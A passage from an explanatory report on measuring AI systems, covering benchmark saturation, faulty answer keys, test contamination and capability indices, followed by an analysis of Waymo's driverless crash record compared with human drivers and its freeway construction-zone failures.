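| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | Nearly 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | Nearly 0 |

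The top models on LiveBench and Math-500 are too close to separate under either count. Their scores on Math-500 run from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five questions, yet with the full count its index of 0.14 would put it in the "low" saturation category. If their scores varied independently, five equally good models would typically show a gap of about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth by luck alone, so the study's categories make sense only with the reduced count. The choice of count matters for LiveCodeBench, which is classed as highly saturated by default but probably does separate its first model from its fifth.

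When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the default to full counts, the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The two most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its size. High saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those less than two years old (42.9%), though a trend this weak could be due to chance. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula gives larger tests a lower index for the same scores. For example, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.97 on a 100-item test and 0.70 on a 10,000-item test.

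Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but this result is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice also made no measurable difference. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key lower the score a perfect system can get. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 97%, because it gets no credit for answering those questions correctly. A system that scores 99% on such a test must be matching some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it memorised them or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the test.

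Wrong answer keys also hide differences between models below the ceiling. Suppose two models actually fail on 1% and 2% of questions. With 3% of the keys wrong, their measured failure rates are about 4.0% and 4.9%. The first model fails half as often as the second but appears to fail only about a fifth less often.

Faulty tasks can have a large effect on benchmark scores. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out of their reliability study. When they compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, every agent's accuracy was much higher on the sound ones. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a wrong key can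 make an agent fail the same task every time.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a faulty task in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. The answer key requires $1,628, which includes the flights the customer wanted to cancel. The agent therefore failed the task, although it made every booking change correctly.

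Such errors may remain even after a benchmark's own maintainers check it. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's maintainers had updated the benchmark in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained.

Scoring errors can also raise scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of tasks from SWE-bench, and the leading agents' scores fell by roughly 12 to 17 points. The top agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place, while the second-place agent dropped from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. The lenient tests had inflated some agents' scores more than others', so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have corrected the error.

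Settings unrelated to the questions can affect scores more than either kind of error. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that cut off each response at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the benchmark recorded empty answers. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

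### What remains after the errors are gone

When models stop improving at around 95%, developers often blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this explanation for 15 older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models of the time and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answer keys, removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

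For most of the benchmarks, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' errors. When errors caused by bad questions were excluded, the average number per model on 300 arithmetic problems from the SVAMP benchmark fell from 18.8 to 4.3. But on the Winograd test, in which models work out what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those errors were real mistakes by the models.

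A model can still be marked correct on a faulty question. Vendrow and colleagues list 27 faulty questions among the 300 they checked from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. That is 9%, although their text says 5%. Yet the average model made only ten errors on all 300. Only one of the 27 had a simple mistake in the answer key. The others were badly written, such as a problem that mentions ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty, and models often gave the intended answer anyway. The highest achievable score on GSM8K is therefore probably above 91%, but it is hard to say by how much.

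Some of the genuine errors followed a pattern. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 pupils. The answer is exactly 737, but a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The models in the study are almost two years old, and newer models may not share their faults. But a fault confined to one kind of question barely lowers a score, so the few remaining errors are still worth reading one by one.

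The method can miss some faults. If every model agrees with a wrong key, nobody inspects the question.

### Questions that everyone or no one gets right

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models, from small to leading ones, on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that test models on pictures and text together. On 49.7% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. On 695 questions, no model answered correctly. A manual check found that 27.8% of these were defective, so most questions that every model gets wrong may be fair.

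Yuan and colleagues removed questions that were defective, that nearly every model could answer, or that models could often answer without seeing the picture. Scores on the remaining 7,262 questions put 27 models in almost the same order as scores on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They also report that the smaller set separates models 78% better, measured by the spread of scores relative to the average.

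Part of that improvement comes from dividing by fewer questions. Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on 10,000 questions, and both always solve the same 5,000. With those removed, they score 90% and 86%. The gap doubles from two points to four, but it is still 200 questions, and it grows only from 6.0 to 6.2 standard errors. Removing easy questions makes a difference look larger without making it much more certain. It does save computing time, though, and running a single mid-sized model on all 18 benchmarks took 775 hours on graphics processors.

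### Tasks without a single right answer

Some tests would have a ceiling below 100% even if they contained no errors. If half the people who ask a vague question want one answer and half want another, a system that sees only the question can satisfy at most half of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. Extra information, such as the user's answer to a follow-up question, can raise the ceiling for some tasks. For others, such as creative writing, part of the gap is a matter of taste, and no extra information will close that part.

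Majumdar applied the saturation index to four types of task. Mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks were saturated well below the maximum. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because models may also cluster at a low score when they share a weakness that later models will overcome.

### Training on test questions and choosing what to report

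If a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and would get 90% of the rest right, it scores 95%. Its error rate on the test is then half what it would be on new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested for memorisation with GSM1k, a new set of problems closely matched to GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some models on the new set. The strongest models showed little sign of memorisation, and all the models could broadly solve the new problems.

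In February 2026, according to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), OpenAI published a statement on why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the coding ability of leading models. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary, scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the benchmark's software projects in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working code. The benchmark also accepted some incorrect solutions.

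Developers can also raise a score by choosing which result to publish. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) lists 57 ways benchmarks can mislead the people who rely on them. One is that developers can run a test as often as they like. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true score of 95%, on a 500-question test. The best of the 20 results will typically be about 96.8%, which makes that version appear to fail a third less often than it really does. Running the chosen version once on fresh questions would remove this advantage.

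### When saturation means that a task is solved

Near-perfect benchmark scores can also show that models are able to do a task, if the questions are sound and represent the task well. Vendrow and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, made no mistakes on the 694 questions in their four simplest sets of arithmetic problems. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.4%, which is good enough for many purposes. A company that needs simple sums has little reason to look for a harder mathematics test. It can choose among the models with near-perfect scores by price or speed, and keep the old test to check that an update hasn't broken anything.

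A high score also helps predict performance on tasks outside the test, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Berriche and colleagues compared ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A single common factor explained 95% of the variation in scores, so an evaluator could roughly predict a model's remaining scores from a few of them. An evaluator who added a similar twenty-fourth task would therefore probably learn little new about a model's overall performance.

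This helps less in choosing between the best models. Suppose each benchmark score is a model's general ability plus a part specific to that test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points among all models, scores on two such tests have a correlation of 0.92. Among leading models, whose ability might vary by only 2 points, the correlation is 0.31. The ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested ranged from small ones with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, and such a wide range makes a strong common factor more likely. But within two pairs of very similar tasks, the models still ranked in quite different orders, largely because one task gave partial credit or accepted alternative names and the other did not.

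### Combining tests into a capability index

Capability indices use the common factor to put models on a single scale. One way to build them is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In its simplest form, θ is a model's ability, b is a question's difficulty, and:

Log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

Under this model, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in the log-odds of a correct answer on every question. An improvement that raises a score from 98% to 99% on a test of equally easy questions would raise a score from 50% to 67% on a test of equally hard ones, which is much easier to see. The index can therefore keep distinguishing models after they saturate the easy tests, as long as it includes questions that the best models still get wrong.

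An index of this kind assumes that a model which is better at one kind of question is better at all of them. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law gets a middling ability score, which is too low for its mathematics and too high for its law. Wrong answer keys also distort the estimate more when scores are close to 100%. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and its log-odds are 3.5 instead of infinite. The estimate would place it below a model that scores 98% on a test with correct keys.

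### Comparing correct answers

Two models that both solve a problem may solve it in different ways. For example, one may go straight to the fault in a program, while the other tries six wrong repairs first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether such differences reveal which model would do better on harder problems.

The researchers recreated saturation with past results. For each half-year, they took the three best models from the previous half-year and kept only the problems that all three had solved. They collected the newer models' full records on these problems, including reasoning and tool use, and discarded every failed attempt. A language model compared the records in pairs and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these comparisons with older models of known ability to predict how well 16 newer models would do on the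 harder problems.

The average squared error of the predictions was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But that baseline is easy to beat. Every model has a perfect score on these problems, so the baseline predicts that each new model will have the average ability of the previous generation, and new models are usually better than that. A fairer baseline would add the typical gain from one half-year to the next.

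The improvement was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity, where models take many actions, but not in science or mathematics. Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers hid it, the error in coding rose from 0.18 to 0.62. Many companies don't publish their models' full reasoning, which limits what outsiders can do with the method. Even with reasoning hidden for all models, though, the coding predictions beat the baseline for all six commercial models the researchers tried.

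The method was least accurate when models changed the most, in early 2025, when developers released the first large group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its predictions, based on older models, underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models tested by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. Its predictions for three ordinary models from the same months were much closer. A safety team that relied only on solved problems would have missed the jump, but even a small set of harder problems with checked answers could have revealed it.

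## The safety record of driverless cars

A driverless taxi has to deal with whatever is on the road, whereas a language model benchmark tests a system on questions that someone chose. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Researchers can therefore compare its cars with human drivers on actual harm, which is rarely possible for other AI systems. The comparison strongly favours the cars. Yet in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

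### From disengagements to crashes per mile

For years, many published statistics on self-driving cars came from tests with a safety driver at the wheel. Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report disengagements, occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

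A low disengagement rate can result from a capable car, an easy route or a safety driver who is slow to take over. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles. One uses crowded streets and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, so it reports 100 disengagements. The other uses quiet roads and tells its drivers to wait, so it reports ten. If five takeovers at each company prevented a crash, the two companies' cars would have crashed equally often without help, despite the tenfold difference in their rates. A company could also improve its rate by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. The California DMV warns that disengagement reports are not meant for comparing companies.

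Disengagements also stop once cars run without a safety driver. According to a California Assembly paper, nearly half of the 9 million test miles were driverless. Companies don't have to report disengagements for cars in commercial service. In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with counts of traffic violations, system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking, crashes and miles driven.

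Measuring crashes per mile also avoids the main weaknesses of a scenario list. The crash rate weights each situation by how often the cars encounter it, including situations nobody thought to list. A call to a remote assistant affects the rate only if it changes whether the car crashes. In the notation used earlier, the crash rate sums u × f over everything that happened on the road, and separate rates for injuries and deaths partly account for c.

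A crash rate leaves out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a collision and other harms, such as a blocked ambulance. It also comes too late to help decide whether a new car is ready. Rules that California approved in April 2026 require ordinary cars to complete 50,000 test miles in each phase, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are consistent with up to 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the study described below, so developers still need scenario tests before launch.

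### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026. The comparison had to account for a large difference in how companies and people report crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

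Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with every report that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, from July 2021 to December 2024. They then narrowed the reports down in stages:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Federal records from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
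| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a person might have reported to police | 159 |
| Waymo crashes among these with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The fourth row depends on the researchers' judgement. They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. If an airbag had inflated, they answered yes. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they leaned towards no. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases together. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

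Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the period, compared with 222 billion by human drivers in the same urban areas. The researchers excluded freeways from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet drive on them.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
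|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Allowing for chance, the overall reduction could plausibly be from 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The Austin result means very little, because human drivers would have had only about 1.9 crashes over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower instead of 4% higher.

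The weights given to the four areas hardly affect the total, though they could have distorted it because Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix while human miles were split mainly between Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives an overall reduction of 67%.

### How much the result depends on judgement

The definition of a crash matters far more than the weights. The 736 crashes include 372 involving Waymo cars with no human driver, and the result changes completely with how many of these an analyst counts:

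| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares every collision its cars had, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to the police. The two rates would be equal only if a reasonable person would have reported about 203 of the 372 crashes. That is more than three times as many as the researchers counted, and an error that large seems unlikely.

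Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against notes of police involvement in the company reports. Such notes appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that they counted too many crashes and so were hard on Waymo. If Waymo's count were too low by the ratio of 180 to 159, the reduction would be 64% instead of 68%. But police may attend a crash without filing a report, so the original estimate could still be right.

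The injury result is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. If all seven had caused an injury, the reduction would be about 72%.

Waymo's cars also often travel empty. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and 25 of those damaged only property. With fewer people in the cars, fewer can get hurt. That benefits the public, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it out, but passengers can't assume that their own risk falls by 81%. Nobody can calculate a separate rate for occupied cars, because Waymo doesn't publish its mileage with and without passengers.

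The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". A careful driver who crashed half as often as average would have about 2.0 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 37% lower than that. The average is the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace typical drivers. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a taxi should expect a smaller benefit.

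### Waymo's own figures

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over a much longer distance, 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than human drivers would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. That paper found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo takes its own crashes from the federal reports and the human crashes from police records, leaving out freeways. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city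 where its taxis drive most.

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The allowance can't explain the serious injury and airbag figures, because they don't include it.

The adjustment for location matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is about 1.3, or 1.9 after the same allowance for unreported crashes. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's taxis spend much of their time on crowded city streets. With the IIHS rate, Waymo's reduction would still be large, at 64% instead of 90% in San Francisco and about 70% instead of 82% across all five areas. The two sources' human rates nearly agree for Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, because a taxi downtown should be compared with other cars downtown,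 but it depends on a statistical model.

The IIHS study, which Waymo welcomed as confirmation of its own work, is not fully independent of that work. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study are included in Waymo's 271 million, and both analyses rely on the company's mileage figures and crash reports. IIHS did choose its own data on human drivers and its own test for which crashes to count, so its findings still add support for Waymo's.

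The improvement also varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo classified. In many of them the taxi was probably the car in front, and better driving by the taxi can only partly prevent that kind of crash. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that reduction could be due to chance.

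### What the record shows about deaths

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. In the four areas covered by the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles, which implies about six involvements over Waymo's distance. This number is higher partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.

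Waymo's main figures group deaths with serious injuries. They imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, this is a reduction of at least 85%. What it implies for deaths depends on how many of the three were fatal:

- If none was fatal, the record is strong evidence of a lower death rate. A fleet that matched the human rate, with six fatal crashes expected, would have only a 0.25% chance of having none.
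- If all three were fatal, the evidence is weak, since the same fleet would have a 15% chance of three or fewer.

The IIHS study can't show whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. No driverless car in its data had a fatal crash, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

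Serious crashes also give indirect evidence about deaths. For human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes involving serious injury or death is fatal. If that proportion holds for Waymo, three such crashes imply about 0.3 fatal ones, far below the expected six. Waymo's death rate is therefore likely to be lower than that of human drivers, but driverless cars may have different kinds of crash. A fault that appeared only at freeway speeds, for example, could cause few injuries in total and a large share of the deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see limits in Waymo's data, including the rarity of catastrophic crashes and the cars' restriction to urban roads that the company has already mapped.

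### Repeated failures that caused no crash

While this record was building up, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed in a few specific situations:

| Period | Situation | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | School buses with their stop signs out | Stopped, then drove on too early | Software update |
| Spring 2026 | Flooded lanes on faster roads | Slowed but might not stop | Tighter weather limits and new maps, as an interim measure |
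| April and May 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Software update and new operating procedures |
| October and November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered them again | No driverless freeway trips |
| Before a September 2026 update | Police directing traffic by hand | Stopped, but might not stay stopped | Software update |

The school bus failure began with a software update in August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses, and the update changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. A car that passed a school bus test in July could therefore have failed the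 same test in October. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.

The construction zone failures came in groups. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove into a closed zone in Phoenix on April 11, five that did so on April 19, and seven that entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Cars running the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. Waymo said the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, changed the software, and began resuming freeway trips on June 25.

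The change did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

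The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including three outside California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that, to return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

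Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company had no permanent fix by November 30. The other concerned cars that stopped for an officer's hand signal but might then enter the intersection without permission, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Waymo had corrected that fault in software before filing the recall.

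### Isolated incidents or missing competence

Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the Route 101 closure involved no injuries or collisions. That description fits if incidents are measured as a share of trips. At February's rate of 400,000 rides a week, the company would have given about 2.3 million rides in the 40 days up to November 9, so even if each of the 11 incidents had disrupted a ride, 99.9995% of rides would have been unaffected.

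Judging the cars' competence at construction zones, though, requires knowing how many closures they met. Eleven failures would mean they handled 78% of closures if they met 50, and 99.8% if they met 5,000. Neither the recall report nor the news coverage gives the number of closures. The DMV's condition for lifting the restriction also depends on how reliably the cars respond to closures, however rarely they encounter them.

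The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The two groups of incidents total 24 entries into freeway construction zones or closed lanes. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as about one in eight. Even that bound assumes the entries were independent, but several cars often entered the same closure on the same night. The people at risk include road workers on foot, who believe the lane is closed.

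Critics see a pattern in these cases that hardly shows up in crash rates. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that the cars are very good in normal conditions but struggle when something unexpected happens, because driving is partly social. Even a driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually stay behind a police car swerving across the road with its lights on. Hogan doubts the attempt to pass would have ended very badly, since the cars are good at avoiding collisions, but supports the pause. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances.

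Waymo's strongest reply is that its taxis prevented 841 injury crashes, by its own calculation. If that is right, people would have been worse off had regulators kept the cars off the road until they could handle every police officer and every row of cones. This is a good argument for allowing the cars on surface streets, where the evidence comes from, but a much weaker one for allowing them on freeways. IIHS excluded freeways, and Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets, so neither analysis compares the cars with human drivers on freeways. The cars might well be safer there too, in which case the freeway ban leads to some avoidable injuries, but these studies can't show whether they are. Restricting freeway driving while leaving the city service alone fits the evidence better than either a full ban or no action.

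The record gives more reason for confidence about new cities. In all five areas, Waymo's injury crash rate was between 65% and 90% below its human benchmark. In Atlanta, the rate was 87% lower after only 8.6 million miles, so the cars' advantage does not seem to depend on years of driving in the same streets. All five areas are warm or mild, however, so their crash rates are little evidence about driving on snow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the company expands. This would be expected if the risks in driving have a heavy tail.

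When Waymo responded to its flooding problem with stricter weather limits, it made its passengers safer and removed some difficult miles from its future record. Human drivers' records include trips made in storms. A comparison of the two records therefore shows how much harm Waymo's service causes as the company runs it, but it is weaker evidence of how well its cars would drive if they had to go everywhere people do.

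These results cannot be assumed to hold for other companies. Cruise, a competitor that ended its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that a person might have reported to police. That would be about twice the human rate if its cars had driven 5 million miles, and about half the human rate if they had driven 20 million. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate its actual rate, and Teoh and colleagues want federal rules to require every company to report its driverless miles by month and location.
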